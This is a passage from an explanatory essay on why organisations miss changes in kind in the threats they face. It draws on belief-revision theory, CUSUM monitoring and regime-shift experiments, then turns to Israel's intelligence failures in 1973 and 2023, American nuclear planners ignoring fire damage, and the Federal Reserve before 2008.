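Karni and Vierø (2010) start from that problem in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One example is from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. To stop ants from crawling into hospital beds, doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors did not conceive that their precaution was contributing to the disease, and Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of an idea that started with zero probability.

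In this theory, people who discover a new possibility make room for it by reducing the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is caused by either bad air or dirty bedding, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. If he then considers mosquitoes and gives them 40%, bad air falls to 40% and bedding to 20%. Bad air is still twice as likely as bedding, so his earlier experience still helps him compare those two causes.

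The 40% figure was made up for the example, because the theory fixes the proportions among the old possibilities but not how much probability the new one should get. Karni and Vierø claim only to predict behaviour "at least partially". Their account also starts when the new possibility is discovered, and an organisation that has misread a threat mostly needs help before then.

Keeping the old proportions could also be a mistake, because what officials learned about the relative likelihood of the old dangers may no longer apply if a threat has changed in kind. In a later version of the theory, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) tested the original theory in an experiment. Participants did not systematically depart from it when the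 new world contained parts of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, they eventually discarded their old beliefs and formed new ones. So people can make this kind of revision, at least in a laboratory and given time.

### Keeping a running total

Factories have a similar problem with machines that drift out of adjustment. Measurements always vary a little, so an engineer has to decide when the variation indicates a fault. The engineer can judge each measurement alone and sound an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from normal. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistical software company SigmaXL, this method produces a false alarm about once in 370 measurements. But if the machine's average shifts by one standard deviation, the method takes about 44 measurements to catch it, because nearly every measurement still looks normal on its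 own.

The *CUSUM* rule (short for cumulative sum) adds small deviations together. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the latest measurement exceeds normal. The engineer keeps a total S and updates it after each measurement:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when the running total, S, passes a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from building up. A second, similar total detects falls. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a rate of about one false alarm in 465 measurements. SigmaXL calculates that the rule catches a shift of one standard deviation after 10.4 measurements on average. So by keeping a total, the engineer finds the shift about four times as fast and has fewer false alarms.

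Beyond that, the engineer has to trade faster detection against more false alarms. Lowering h from 5 to 4 cuts the delay to about 8 measurements but causes a false alarm roughly every 170 measurements. If the fault is already there when monitoring begins, starting the total at h/2 instead of zero shortens the delay. In SigmaXL's calculation, with h at 5, it falls to 6.35 measurements, and false alarms come slightly more often, once in 430.

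For a single indicator measured once a week, the standard settings mean a false alarm about every nine years and a delay of ten weeks in detecting a shift. An organisation that watches a hundred independent indicators with the same settings would get a false alarm roughly every five weeks.

The officials with the fault reports could use the same method. They would add 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) for each week with a report, subtract 0.25 for each week without one, and never let the total fall below zero. The total would return to zero only when quiet weeks had cancelled the evidence, whereas officials who explain away each report in effect reset it to zero every time.

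JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* explains that the method also suits gradual drift. But it has two serious limits as a warning of a change in kind. First, an engineer needs a long record of normal measurements and enough time to collect more, and the attacks of 11 September were over in less than two hours. Second, the alarm cannot distinguish more of the old threat from a new one, so a run of ordinary hijackings would also have set it off.

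### Acting before believing

The officials can have good reason to act before they think the shift is real. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50. If p is the probability of the shift, the precaution is worth 50p on average, so they should take it whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%. More generally, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss averted.

After two reports the officials put the probability of a shift at 0.9%, and after three at 2.6%. They should therefore act on the third report, four reports before they would think a shift more likely than not. Officials who treat each report as only 1.2 times more likely if a shift has happened won't reach 2% until the seventeenth.

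An organisation that follows this rule will usually seem to have overreacted. After three reports the odds are 27 to 999, or 1 to 37. If it acted in 38 such situations, it would spend 38 units and on average avert one loss of 50. It would come out ahead, but 37 of the 38 precautions would prove unnecessary, and it would have to justify the spending on each of them. If people stop taking warnings seriously after the first dozen, the real cost of each precaution is higher than 1 and the threshold should rise.

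The figure of 2% depends entirely on how drastic the precaution is. On 11 September, a belief of 2% or 3% could have justified getting fighters into the air early, but it would have been nowhere near enough to justify shooting down an airliner.

The threshold also depends on how much of the loss the precaution averts. If it averts only half, the threshold doubles to 4%, which the officials reach at the fourth report. After a change in kind, more of the old response may avert none of the loss, so the rule helps only an organisation that has a different response available.

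Engineers who use CUSUM can weigh costs in much the same way. The software company SAS lists "economic design" among the main methods for choosing h and k, alongside methods based on error probabilities or on the average time to an alarm. With any of these methods, engineers set the limit before the measurements come in. Proposals for triggers in AI policy are based on the same idea.

### When people see shifts too late and too early

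Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people detect changes when they have all the numbers they need. A computer showed subjects a series of red and blue balls. It drew first from a mostly red urn, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw. The urns were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, so a blue ball was sometimes weak evidence of a switch and sometimes strong. Subjects could see the chance of a switch and the urn split throughout.

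In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago each watched 18 series of ten balls. After every ball they estimated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for closer estimates. Overall, they adjusted their estimates too little. After a blue ball, their median estimate rose by 8.4 percentage points when it should have risen by 15.8. The shortfall in points was largest where switches were common and the urns were very different, with a rise of 11.6 points where 23.1 was correct. It was smaller in points but larger in proportion in the most stable environment with the weakest evidence, where the estimate rose by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. Subjects overreacted in only one of the twelve environments, so taken alone, this study is mostly evidence that people react too slowly.

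The other two studies found both errors. In the second, Massey and Wu showed 32 undergraduates series of balls chosen so that different evidence led to nearly the same correct answer. For example, three reds followed by three blues, from similar urns that rarely switched, implied a 41% chance of a switch. So did a series with only two blues among six balls, when the urns were more distinct and switched more often. Subjects tended to overestimate the chance of a switch when the balls suggested one but switches were rare, and to underestimate it when the balls showed little sign of a switch but conditions made one likely.

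In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Ideally, they would have started predicting blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. On average, they waited until the probability of a switch was 90% in the most unstable environment with the clearest evidence, but started predicting blue at 11% in the most stable environment with the weakest evidence.

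Massey and Wu call this pattern *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the signal in front of them and too little to how reliable it is or how often things change. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had earlier found something similar with coins. If a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but we don't know which side, 32 heads in 60 tosses is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than 4 heads in 5, because heads lead by four instead of three. Most people find 4 heads in 5 more convincing.

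These results count against the idea that people are simply slow to see change. The officials with the fault reports are in a very stable environment with moderately informative clues, where system neglect would make them relatively prone to see a change too soon. People are most likely to react too slowly where change is frequent and the signs are clear. Companies have made both mistakes. Massey and Wu mention Xerox, which moved resources towards an X-ray method of making semiconductors that did not become dominant, and Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, but they warn against reading too much into such stories.

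The subjects also had an advantage that no organisation has. They knew there were only two urns, and the experimenters told them what was in each and how often the urn switched.

At least one close repetition has found the same pattern. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, ran a version of the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and again found overreaction in stable, noisy environments and underreaction in unstable, precise ones. George Wu worked on both papers, so this was not a fully independent check. In the scans, activity in a frontoparietal network varied with how sensitive each person was to the reliability of the signals, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with sensitivity to the chance of a switch. If these are separate abilities, someone could be good at judging how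 reliable a source is and still be bad at judging how likely a change is.

Practice helps unevenly. In the first of the 2005 studies, subjects improved over the first few series and then mostly stopped. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found significant improvement in some of 12 environments and virtually none in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was. Their subjects could try again within minutes, but officials may meet only one change in kind in a career. If they dismiss a clue that was right, they may not find out for years.

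## How a settled belief absorbs contrary signals: Israel in 1973 and 2023

The officials with the fault reports knew what each report was, but people can also mistake evidence for something they expected. In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman describe showing playing cards to 28 students. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. They showed each card for 10 milliseconds at first and then for longer, up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. Students typically needed 28 milliseconds for a normal card and 114 for a trick card. Even at a full second, they failed to recognise about one trick card in ten.

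Before they recognised the trick cards, all but one of the students reported at least one as a normal card, for example by calling the black four of hearts a four of spades. About half sometimes reported an in-between colour such as purple. Others got stuck, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Students improved quickly once they had seen such cards. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card if it was the first card they saw, 230 after one earlier trick card, and 84 after two or three.

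Glimpsing a card is only loosely comparable to analysing intelligence for months, but Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, drew on research of this kind in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argued that people form a picture quickly and then fit new information into it. In one experiment he described, people watched photographs come slowly into focus. Those who started with the blurriest version needed a sharper image than the others before they could name the object, apparently because they had guessed early and stuck to the guess. Analysts who follow a subject from its first unclear reports are in a similar position, so Heuer thought a newcomer might notice what they miss.

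Robert Jervis argued in 1968 that people can reconcile contrary information with their beliefs more easily if it arrives in small pieces than if it arrives all at once, much as the officials could dismiss seven fault reports one at a time. Jervis did not think this habit was simply irrational. A scientist who dropped a good theory at the first odd measurement would make little progress.

### What Egypt needed for a war

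In 1967 Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Both countries attacked on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and took Israel by surprise. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed a theory that prevailed in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. Israelis call it the *conceptzia*, or the Concept. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, give its two premises:

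- Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had enough air power to support a major ground attack.
- Syria would not attack without Egypt's help.

Aman concluded that there would be no war for at least several years. Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, notes that the first premise depends on another assumption, that if Egypt attacked, it would try to regain all its lost territory.

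The Concept was a fair description of Egyptian thinking when Aman adopted it. Israel had learned from good sources that Egyptian leaders had told the Soviet Union they needed long-range aircraft before they could fight. But in October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they had, and dismissed the war minister, who objected. The Egyptians now planned to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land a few miles deep on the other side. Anti-aircraft missiles on their own bank could protect troops that close, so Egypt did not need to control the air. According to Hanauer and Connell, Sadat wanted to force Israel to negotiate the return of Sinai by trapping it in a war of attrition it could not sustain.

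Egypt still could not have retaken Sinai by force, so the Concept remained correct in a sense, but it had become irrelevant because Egypt no longer meant to try. Israel's air superiority could not deter the smaller war Egypt planned instead, and another hundred aircraft would probably not have changed that. The threat had therefore changed in kind as far as deterrence was concerned. For the Israeli army, which contained the attack once its reserves reached the front, the change was closer to one of degree.

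Aman saw most of the preparations and had an explanation for nearly all of them.

| What Israel observed | How analysts explained it |
| --- | --- |
| Syria massed troops opposite the Golan Heights, and on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan warned that they were ready to attack | Syria was nervous after losing a dozen aircraft in an air battle on 13 September, and would not attack alone |
| Egypt began a large exercise along the canal on 1 October | Egypt held such exercises every year |
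| Photographs from 4 October showed an unusually large Egyptian force at the canal | It was part of the exercise, or Egypt feared an Israeli attack |
| Soviet families hurriedly left Egypt and Syria on 4 and 5 October | The Soviets had quarrelled with their hosts, or expected fighting that Israel would start |

The last item troubled Aman more than the others. Even so, in its estimate of 5 October, Aman listed the signs of an offensive at the canal and then judged an Egyptian attack improbable because it thought Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. That night a well-placed Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. The army had planned on at least 48 hours' notice, but Israel started to mobilise its reserves on the morning of 6 October and the attack came at about two that afternoon.

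In the days before the 1973 war, one junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise was a disguise for an all-out assault. His superior in Southern Command did not pass them on (Jones and Pinfold, 2025, *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*).

Aman's confidence also came from a recent success. In the spring of 1973 Israeli sources warned of an attack in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the warnings seriously and raised the army's alert level, at considerable expense. The head of Aman, Eliyahu Zeira, had said that war was unlikely, and no war came. This gave Zeira more authority and Elazar less reason to overrule him in October. It is still unclear whether Sadat meant to attack that spring. If he did and then postponed, the quiet summer was poor evidence for the Concept, but the Israelis could not easily have known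 that.

### The attack Israel planned for in 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border into southern Israel. They and others who followed killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage.

The army's General Staff had regarded rockets as the main danger from Gaza. It estimated the arsenal at about 15,000 rockets, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, a report on evidence given to an army review. Southern Command had also planned for a surprise ground attack, but its most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. The army later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the real attack. That is on the order of a hundred times as many attackers as in the scenario, and at least fourteen times as many crossings.

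The army relied on sensors, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns to defend the border so that it could keep fewer soldiers there. Hanauer and Connell describe how Hamas cut the power to the sensors or destroyed them at the start of the attack. The soldiers at one outpost that fell had prepared mostly for disturbances along the fence and had not trained adequately for a large raid, according to an inquiry summarised in Ynetnews' *IDF probe*.

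More soldiers on alert would have helped a great deal. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, a battalion commander who was among the first to respond, said that with one hour's warning he would have had his fighters outside and equipped and the roads closed. So for the infantry, the attack was arguably a very large change in degree. For the cameras and remote guns, it looks like a change in kind, because more of the same design would mainly have given Hamas more targets.

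These plans rested on a belief that Israelis now also call a conceptzia. As Hanauer and Connell describe it, the belief was that Hamas lacked the means for a large ground invasion and would not want one, because it benefited from calm through the wages of Gazans who worked in Israel and money from the Gulf.

Israelis had some evidence for the second part. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, most recently in May 2023. Hamas may also have encouraged the belief deliberately by talking, on channels it expected Israel to monitor, about avoiding war. According to Ynetnews, even Raad Saad, who wrote Hamas's operational plan for the invasion, opposed carrying it out because he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. His superiors, Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post. The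 Israeli analysts had probably judged the damage to Hamas correctly, but they were wrong to think its leaders would not accept it.

### Jericho Wall

Israel had a Hamas document describing a mass assault on the Gaza Division, which guards the border, and on nearby communities. The army code-named it "Jericho Wall", and since December 2025 a panel under a retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining what the army did with it. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ*, an Arabic account of the panel's preliminary findings, Israel received intelligence about a plan to break through the division's defences as early as 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the army issued planning guidance for studying the threat, but no significant operational work followed. Hamas updated the plan in 2019.

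A detailed version of the plan reached Aman in the spring of 2022, and in May the division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis with maps and a description of the expected attack. The heads of Southern Command, Aman and the Operations Directorate all saw the analysis. They did not know about the earlier versions, so they discussed the plan as something new, although it had been developing for years. This is a weakness in Heuer's advice about newcomers, because these officers could not see how far the plan had advanced when they were new to it themselves.

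On 27 July 2022, Ynetnews reports, the head of the Operations Division told a General Staff meeting to prepare for war with Hamas on the basis of the plan, but nobody acted on the order. He also concluded there that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised its preparations as a drill or mistook its own heightened readiness for an Israeli threat. That November, Southern Command produced a summary of about 60 pages on a future campaign. One page raised the possibility of a large attack above ground, which it called a "raid" and not an "invasion". When Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023 and visited the command, no officer told him about the plan, and he learned of it after the war had begun.

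Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought that Hamas was using it as a guide for building up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. If so, Hamas would be expected to hold drills even when no attack was near. The main dissenter was V., a warrant officer in Aman's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, who had translated the plan into Hebrew. Ynet's *3 שנים אחרי, הנגדת ו' סוף-סוף קיבלה הכרה מצה"ל*, a Hebrew account of her warnings, quotes an email from July 2023 about an exercise that Hamas had held in May. Two companies of its elite Nukhba force had practised shooting down aircraft, seizing a kibbutz and killing all the cadets at a military college. The fighters had shouted a verse that V. recognised from the opening of the plan.

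That verse was an unusually good clue to Hamas's intentions. Hamas would train its men whether or not it meant to invade, but it was much more likely to rehearse this plan line by line if it took the plan seriously. The clue did not settle the matter, since an army can rehearse a plan for years without using it. A senior intelligence officer replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary", and asked where to draw the line between posing and reality.

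Other reports got similar responses. Soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, reported men approaching the fence with maps and digging holes. A superior once told them that the men were farmers. Two months before the attack, a human source gave the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, information about Hamas's plans that included the date. Wagner notes that the source was new and unproven. The service reasoned that it would hear more if the plan were close to being carried out. People who trust their warning system this much can ignore a first report because no second one follows.

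On 26 September the Gaza Division discussed how it would get warning of a raid. The material covered 11 Nukhba exercises and eight larger ones. V. was not invited, but beforehand she told the participants that analysts had fully examined only four of the exercises and had given about 90% of the recordings only a first listening. She and her commander wrote that Hamas was now practising an operational plan, and that existing sources might not give enough warning to stop it. Others in the division's intelligence staff read the same exercises as routine training towards a distant goal, and their view prevailed.

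A few hours before the attack, Israel detected several dozen Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, which would work better inside Israel. Halevi discussed this with senior officers in the early morning. Hamas had done the same during earlier exercises, so they decided this was probably another exercise and they could come back to it later. The head of the Operations Division had described a similar disguise 14 months before.

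### How far the inquiries can be trusted

The army released the results of its own main investigation in February 2025. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, quotes a military official who spoke of a "complete failure", and reports that the army had grossly underestimated Hamas. According to DW, the investigators concluded from captured documents and interrogations that Hamas had considered the attack as early as May 2021, and that Aman did not know of the plan then. This fits poorly with the Numa panel's later finding about reports from 2016 and 2017. Perhaps Aman had the outline on file and nobody connected it with what Hamas was preparing.

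In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's investigations. The panel went through 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, according to JNS, a news agency. It found that Israel had not lacked information, and that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had handled it properly. The six causes it listed, as reported by Israel National News, include a mistaken conception of Hamas, the neglect of Jericho Wall, and a persistent gap between how the army defined threats and what it did about them. As an example of this gap, a senior official told Ynetnews that the General Staff had relabelled Hamas a "terror army" some years earlier, but the army kept planning as if it faced a terrorist organisation.

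The panel also criticised the army's investigators for often lacking expertise and, in key cases, looking too narrowly at particular hours of the attack. Later that month, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025) reported that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, had dismissed several senior officers and reprimanded others. On 4 October 2026, Zamir presented the army's main lessons and gave V. a certificate of appreciation.

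No investigation of the politicians has yet had comparable access, and Numa's mandate covers only military officials. Three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and critics of the government worried about lost evidence and confused testimony (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). An army that investigates itself will mostly find military causes, and Wagner suspected as early as January 2024 that leakers had selected material to keep attention on the military. The record therefore shows much more about what officers did with Jericho Wall than about what ministers knew or wanted. Ynetnews reports that the early version of the plan reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2018, whereas Jones and Pinfold, writing in 2025, had found no evidence that anyone told the political leadership about Jericho Wall.

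### The unit whose job is to disagree

After 1973 Israel tried to protect itself against another Concept. Aman set up a small devil's advocate unit, known in Aramaic as *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely", which routinely argues against the prevailing assessment. Another procedure was supposed to let analysts of any rank send dissenting views to senior levels.

The unit did warn in 2023. Israel's Channel 12 reported in January 2024 that the unit's head had issued four warnings in the three weeks before the attack, two of them in writing. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because deep processes were changing the strategic situation. As far as the public accounts show, he gave no date, place or method. He has said that the two written warnings went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, but this is his own account and does not establish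 who read them.

The accounts do not explain why nothing changed, but two reasons seem likely. Leaders had heard broad warnings all year, including the General Staff's caution that Israel's enemies might exploit its quarrel over judicial reform. The unit's warnings were also broad, so an official who accepted its argument would still not have known whether to move a battalion to the border or prepare for rockets. V. had the specific evidence that the unit's papers seem to have lacked. If someone had combined her analysis of the exercises with the unit's argument about Hamas's intentions, the case would have been much harder to dismiss, as Jervis would have predicted.

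The unit's objections may also carry less weight because its job is to argue the other side. If it objects to 90% of correct assessments and 95% of wrong ones, an objection multiplies the odds that an assessment is wrong by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Readers who know this can ignore it. Objections from a unit that rarely objected would carry more weight, but that unit would not guarantee that somebody argues the other side.

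In addition to Aman's unit, the army set up "red teams" in the weeks before the attack to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. According to Ynetnews, they reported at the end of September that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation, which was largely the existing view. Their next deadline was in November. People asked to challenge a view can end up repeating it, particularly if they start from the same reports.

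### Noise, belief, politics and inevitability

Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor, that noise had obscured the signals, also fits some of the Israeli evidence well. Egypt held military exercises at the canal every year, and Hamas had activated SIM cards before. False alarms made both harder to interpret. In early 2023 the Israeli army received a warning of an attack that never came and judged it a false alarm. By some accounts, Hamas had planned to attack around Passover and cancelled when it noticed the army's precautions. If so, the warning was correct but still made later warnings somewhat less credible.

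Siman-Tov and V. had each found the pattern and reported it in writing to their superiors, and in 2023 the superiors also had the enemy's plan to compare it with. Noise therefore doesn't explain what happened to the clearest signals.

Israel's difficulty in 2023 came partly from having too little information about Hamas's intentions. Hanauer and Connell report that Unit 8200 reduced its staff on Gaza in 2021 and stopped collecting intelligence at night and at weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. The attackers carried handheld radios on 7 October. But one reason for these cuts was the belief that Hamas was a minor danger, so the lack of information partly supports the explanation that a fixed belief caused the failure.

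That explanation is strongest where people had the same evidence and disagreed. On 5 October 1973 Aman recorded the signs of an offensive but set them aside because of a premise about air power. In the discussion of 26 September 2023, participants interpreted the same 19 exercises in opposite ways. The Numa panel's preliminary view is that the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of Aman, and kept even detailed intelligence from changing the assessment. Belief does not explain everything, though. In July 2022 a general took Jericho Wall seriously enough to order preparations, but the army made none.

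Jones and Pinfold think the deeper cause was political. They say the intelligence agencies deferred to assumptions and priorities set by the Prime Minister's Office, and that analysts' warnings did not change them. The government was concentrating on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Wagner adds that it had reasons to keep its supporters among the West Bank settlers happy, and that the Gaza Division sent three battalions to the West Bank in the weeks before the attack. Egypt's intelligence chief reportedly told Netanyahu in late September that something big was coming. An Egyptian official described Netanyahu as uninterested, but Netanyahu's office denied there had been a warning.

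Political priorities help explain where the troops and the listeners were, but they explain less convincingly how officers interpreted Jericho Wall. The detailed plan arrived in the spring of 2022, when Netanyahu was out of office, and the army neglected it then too. A former head of Aman's Palestinian department has said that civilian leaders across the political spectrum shared the belief that governing would moderate Hamas. So a policy that successive governments preferred may have mattered more than the interests of one coalition. Similarly, in 1973 Israel's political leaders believed in the Concept as firmly as Aman did.

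The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and every remedy creates new problems. If analysts warn more readily, they produce more false alarms and people stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, the advocate's objections may become a ritual. Betts also thought that the fault lay more often with the people who received intelligence than with those who produced it. Israel's experience supports his argument. It studied the 1973 failure for fifty years and built institutions to prevent another, yet the 2023 failure resembled it. The students in the card experiment learned to expect trick cards after seeing two or three within minutes, but Israel's failures were fifty years apart, and few of those in charge in 2023 had been in charge in 1973.

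But Betts's claim is about failures in general, and Israel may still have been able to avoid these two. In 1973 the army might have mobilised a day earlier on the evidence it had. In 2023 the officers who met during the night could have put the border outposts on alert without believing that an invasion was likely, since a few hours of lost sleep would have done little harm, though they reportedly worried that Hamas would notice any change on the ground. Wagner objects to the idea that failures are inevitable for a different reason. He would judge analysts by whether they met professional standards, such as recording why they rejected a competing hypothesis, and would not count an honest mistake by analysts who met those standards as an intelligence failure.

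Betts's practical advice was to prepare for being surprised, and the army now seems to agree. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), Zamir named wider security margins as one of the greatest lessons of the attack, and said that the army must grow and was building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war. More soldiers on the border would have saved many lives on 7 October and would help against another attack of that kind, but they would help much less against an enemy who found a route that soldiers at a fence can't block.

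## How routines, expertise and pressure preserve the old response

In Israel, a belief about Hamas shaped how officers read the evidence. But an organisation can also keep an old response when nobody in it has strong beliefs about the threat. For example, its experts may only know how to measure the old danger, or its departments may only share information that used to matter.

### Blast without fire

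An atomic bomb that explodes over a city knocks down buildings by blast and starts fires, which can merge into a single mass fire. For decades, American nuclear planners calculated blast damage but left out fire damage. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden used declassified documents and interviews to find out why.

Her explanation starts before the atomic bomb, with the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing, in which a crew aims at a particular target such as a factory. Planners needed to know how much blast would destroy the target, and their experts became very good at predicting this. They had no comparable need to know how a whole city burns. The atomic bombs of 1945 caused enormous fires, but planners kept concentrating on blast, according to Atomic Archive's review of the book.

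Eden calls an outlook like this an *organisational frame*. Her definition, quoted by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes in his review of the book, covers what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem and which solutions it will accept. A frame can strengthen itself. An organisation that cares about blast hires blast experts and pays for blast research, and after twenty years its blast figures are far better than its fire figures. Leaving out the fire figures can then look like ordinary scientific caution.

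Because of the omission, planners underestimated the damage each warhead would do and wanted more of them. According to Eden, this is partly why the United States built far more warheads than its war planning required. She estimates that the true death toll could be two to five times what the planners' models predicted.

Experts disagree about whether fire damage is predictable. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden says she was convinced by two physicists, Theodore Postol and Harold Brode. They held that when a large weapon explodes in or near a city, the fire will reach further than the blast in most weather, and that the fire's range is about as predictable as the blast's. Another group of researchers, who modelled fire on a smaller scale, thought mass fires were unpredictable. The Pentagon decided in 1992 not to rethink fire damage in its war plan, and Eden wrote in 2006 that advocates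 of including it had still not succeeded.

A hostile review in Physics Today said that newcomers to a field sometimes "discover" a fact that specialists have long known, and accused Eden and Postol of seeing a conspiracy. But Eden's argument doesn't require that nobody knew about fire. If specialists knew and planners still left it out of the war plan, that is better evidence for a frame than ignorance would be.

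Hughes suggested that planners may have found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared public disgust. Eden had looked for signs of this and found none. She does describe a briefing where someone asked how many people the war plan would kill. The briefing officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on. His slides gave the percentage of each type of target destroyed but no figures for deaths.

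A comparison with Britain would test Eden's account. In the Second World War the Royal Air Force set out to burn German cities, so if doctrine determines what experts learn to measure, British planners should have known more about fire than American ones. Eden asked historians about the British side but did not search the archives herself.

### What the Federal Reserve talked about

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had a large staff of economists and excellent access to financial data, but its members were slow to recognise the crisis of 2008. Lenders had made risky "subprime" mortgages, which banks packaged into securities. Financial companies held these securities or borrowed against them. When homeowners stopped paying, the losses spread through this chain.

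In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) looked for the reason in the committee's transcripts. An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, describes how they read the transcripts of meetings from 2000 to 2008 closely and also ran a topic model on them. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text they account for.

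Macroeconomics dominated the meetings. The committee did discuss the separate parts of the crisis, but the topic model suggested that it never connected them. The officials in the earlier example might have missed a shift because seven offices each held one fault report, whereas the committee's members discussed all the parts in the same room. The members generally read discomforting facts in a positive light, and showed surprisingly little sense of a serious meltdown even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008.

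Fligstein and colleagues blame the frame macroeconomists use, which consists mostly of national totals such as output, employment and inflation. Someone who thinks this way would probably see a wave of foreclosures as a drag on house-building and household spending that a central bank could manage. Those totals don't show how a foreclosure in Florida can contribute to a bank failure in New York.

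Golub, Kaya and Reay reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*. In an article for VoxEU, they report that only 12 of 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near-collapse in 1998 had frightened regulators about this kind of connection.

Topic-model counts like these can't show whether members missed the danger or were just keeping to the agenda, because a committee that sets interest rates will talk about macroeconomics whatever its members privately understand. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* identifies five people who seemed to grasp the situation in 2008, including William Dudley of the New York Fed and Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed. So the macroeconomic frame did not stop individuals from seeing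 the danger, though it may have stopped the committee from acting on it.

The committee also lacked information. The Levy Institute (2024) notes that the committee had no hard numbers on the run that brought down the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, and learned what collateral it was accepting for emergency loans only after making them. One member, Richard Fisher, worried aloud about "almost lending blind". This is evidence that the frame was not the only cause. But organisations collect the figures their models use, so the frame may also explain some of the missing data, as it did when Israel stopped listening to Hamas's radios.

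### The same parts, connected differently

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied why companies lose their markets to products built from familiar parts. One example is a maker of large ceiling fans. If customers switch to central air conditioning, the company can see at once that it knows nothing about compressors and refrigerants. If they switch to portable fans, it already knows about blades, motors and controls and may think it understands the new product. But the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, so its size and weight affect the rest of the design in ways that did not matter on the ceiling.

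They call a change like the portable fan an *architectural innovation* because it changes how the parts work together but not the principle behind each part.

Established companies miss changes in kind because of how they are organised. Once the industry has settled on a design, a company that makes fans sets up a motor group and a blade group, and the two meet about whatever that design makes important. Engineers also learn what to ignore. Those who design the controls need to know the motor's torque but not what the motor is made of, so they stop asking about its materials. After some years nobody remembers that these habits depend on the old design. If the design changes, the two groups keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things.

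A carmaker ran into this problem in the 1970s when its engineers used their usual method to design a bonnet in a stronger, lighter steel. In tests, the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers then discovered that their method worked well with ordinary steel for reasons no one quite understood.

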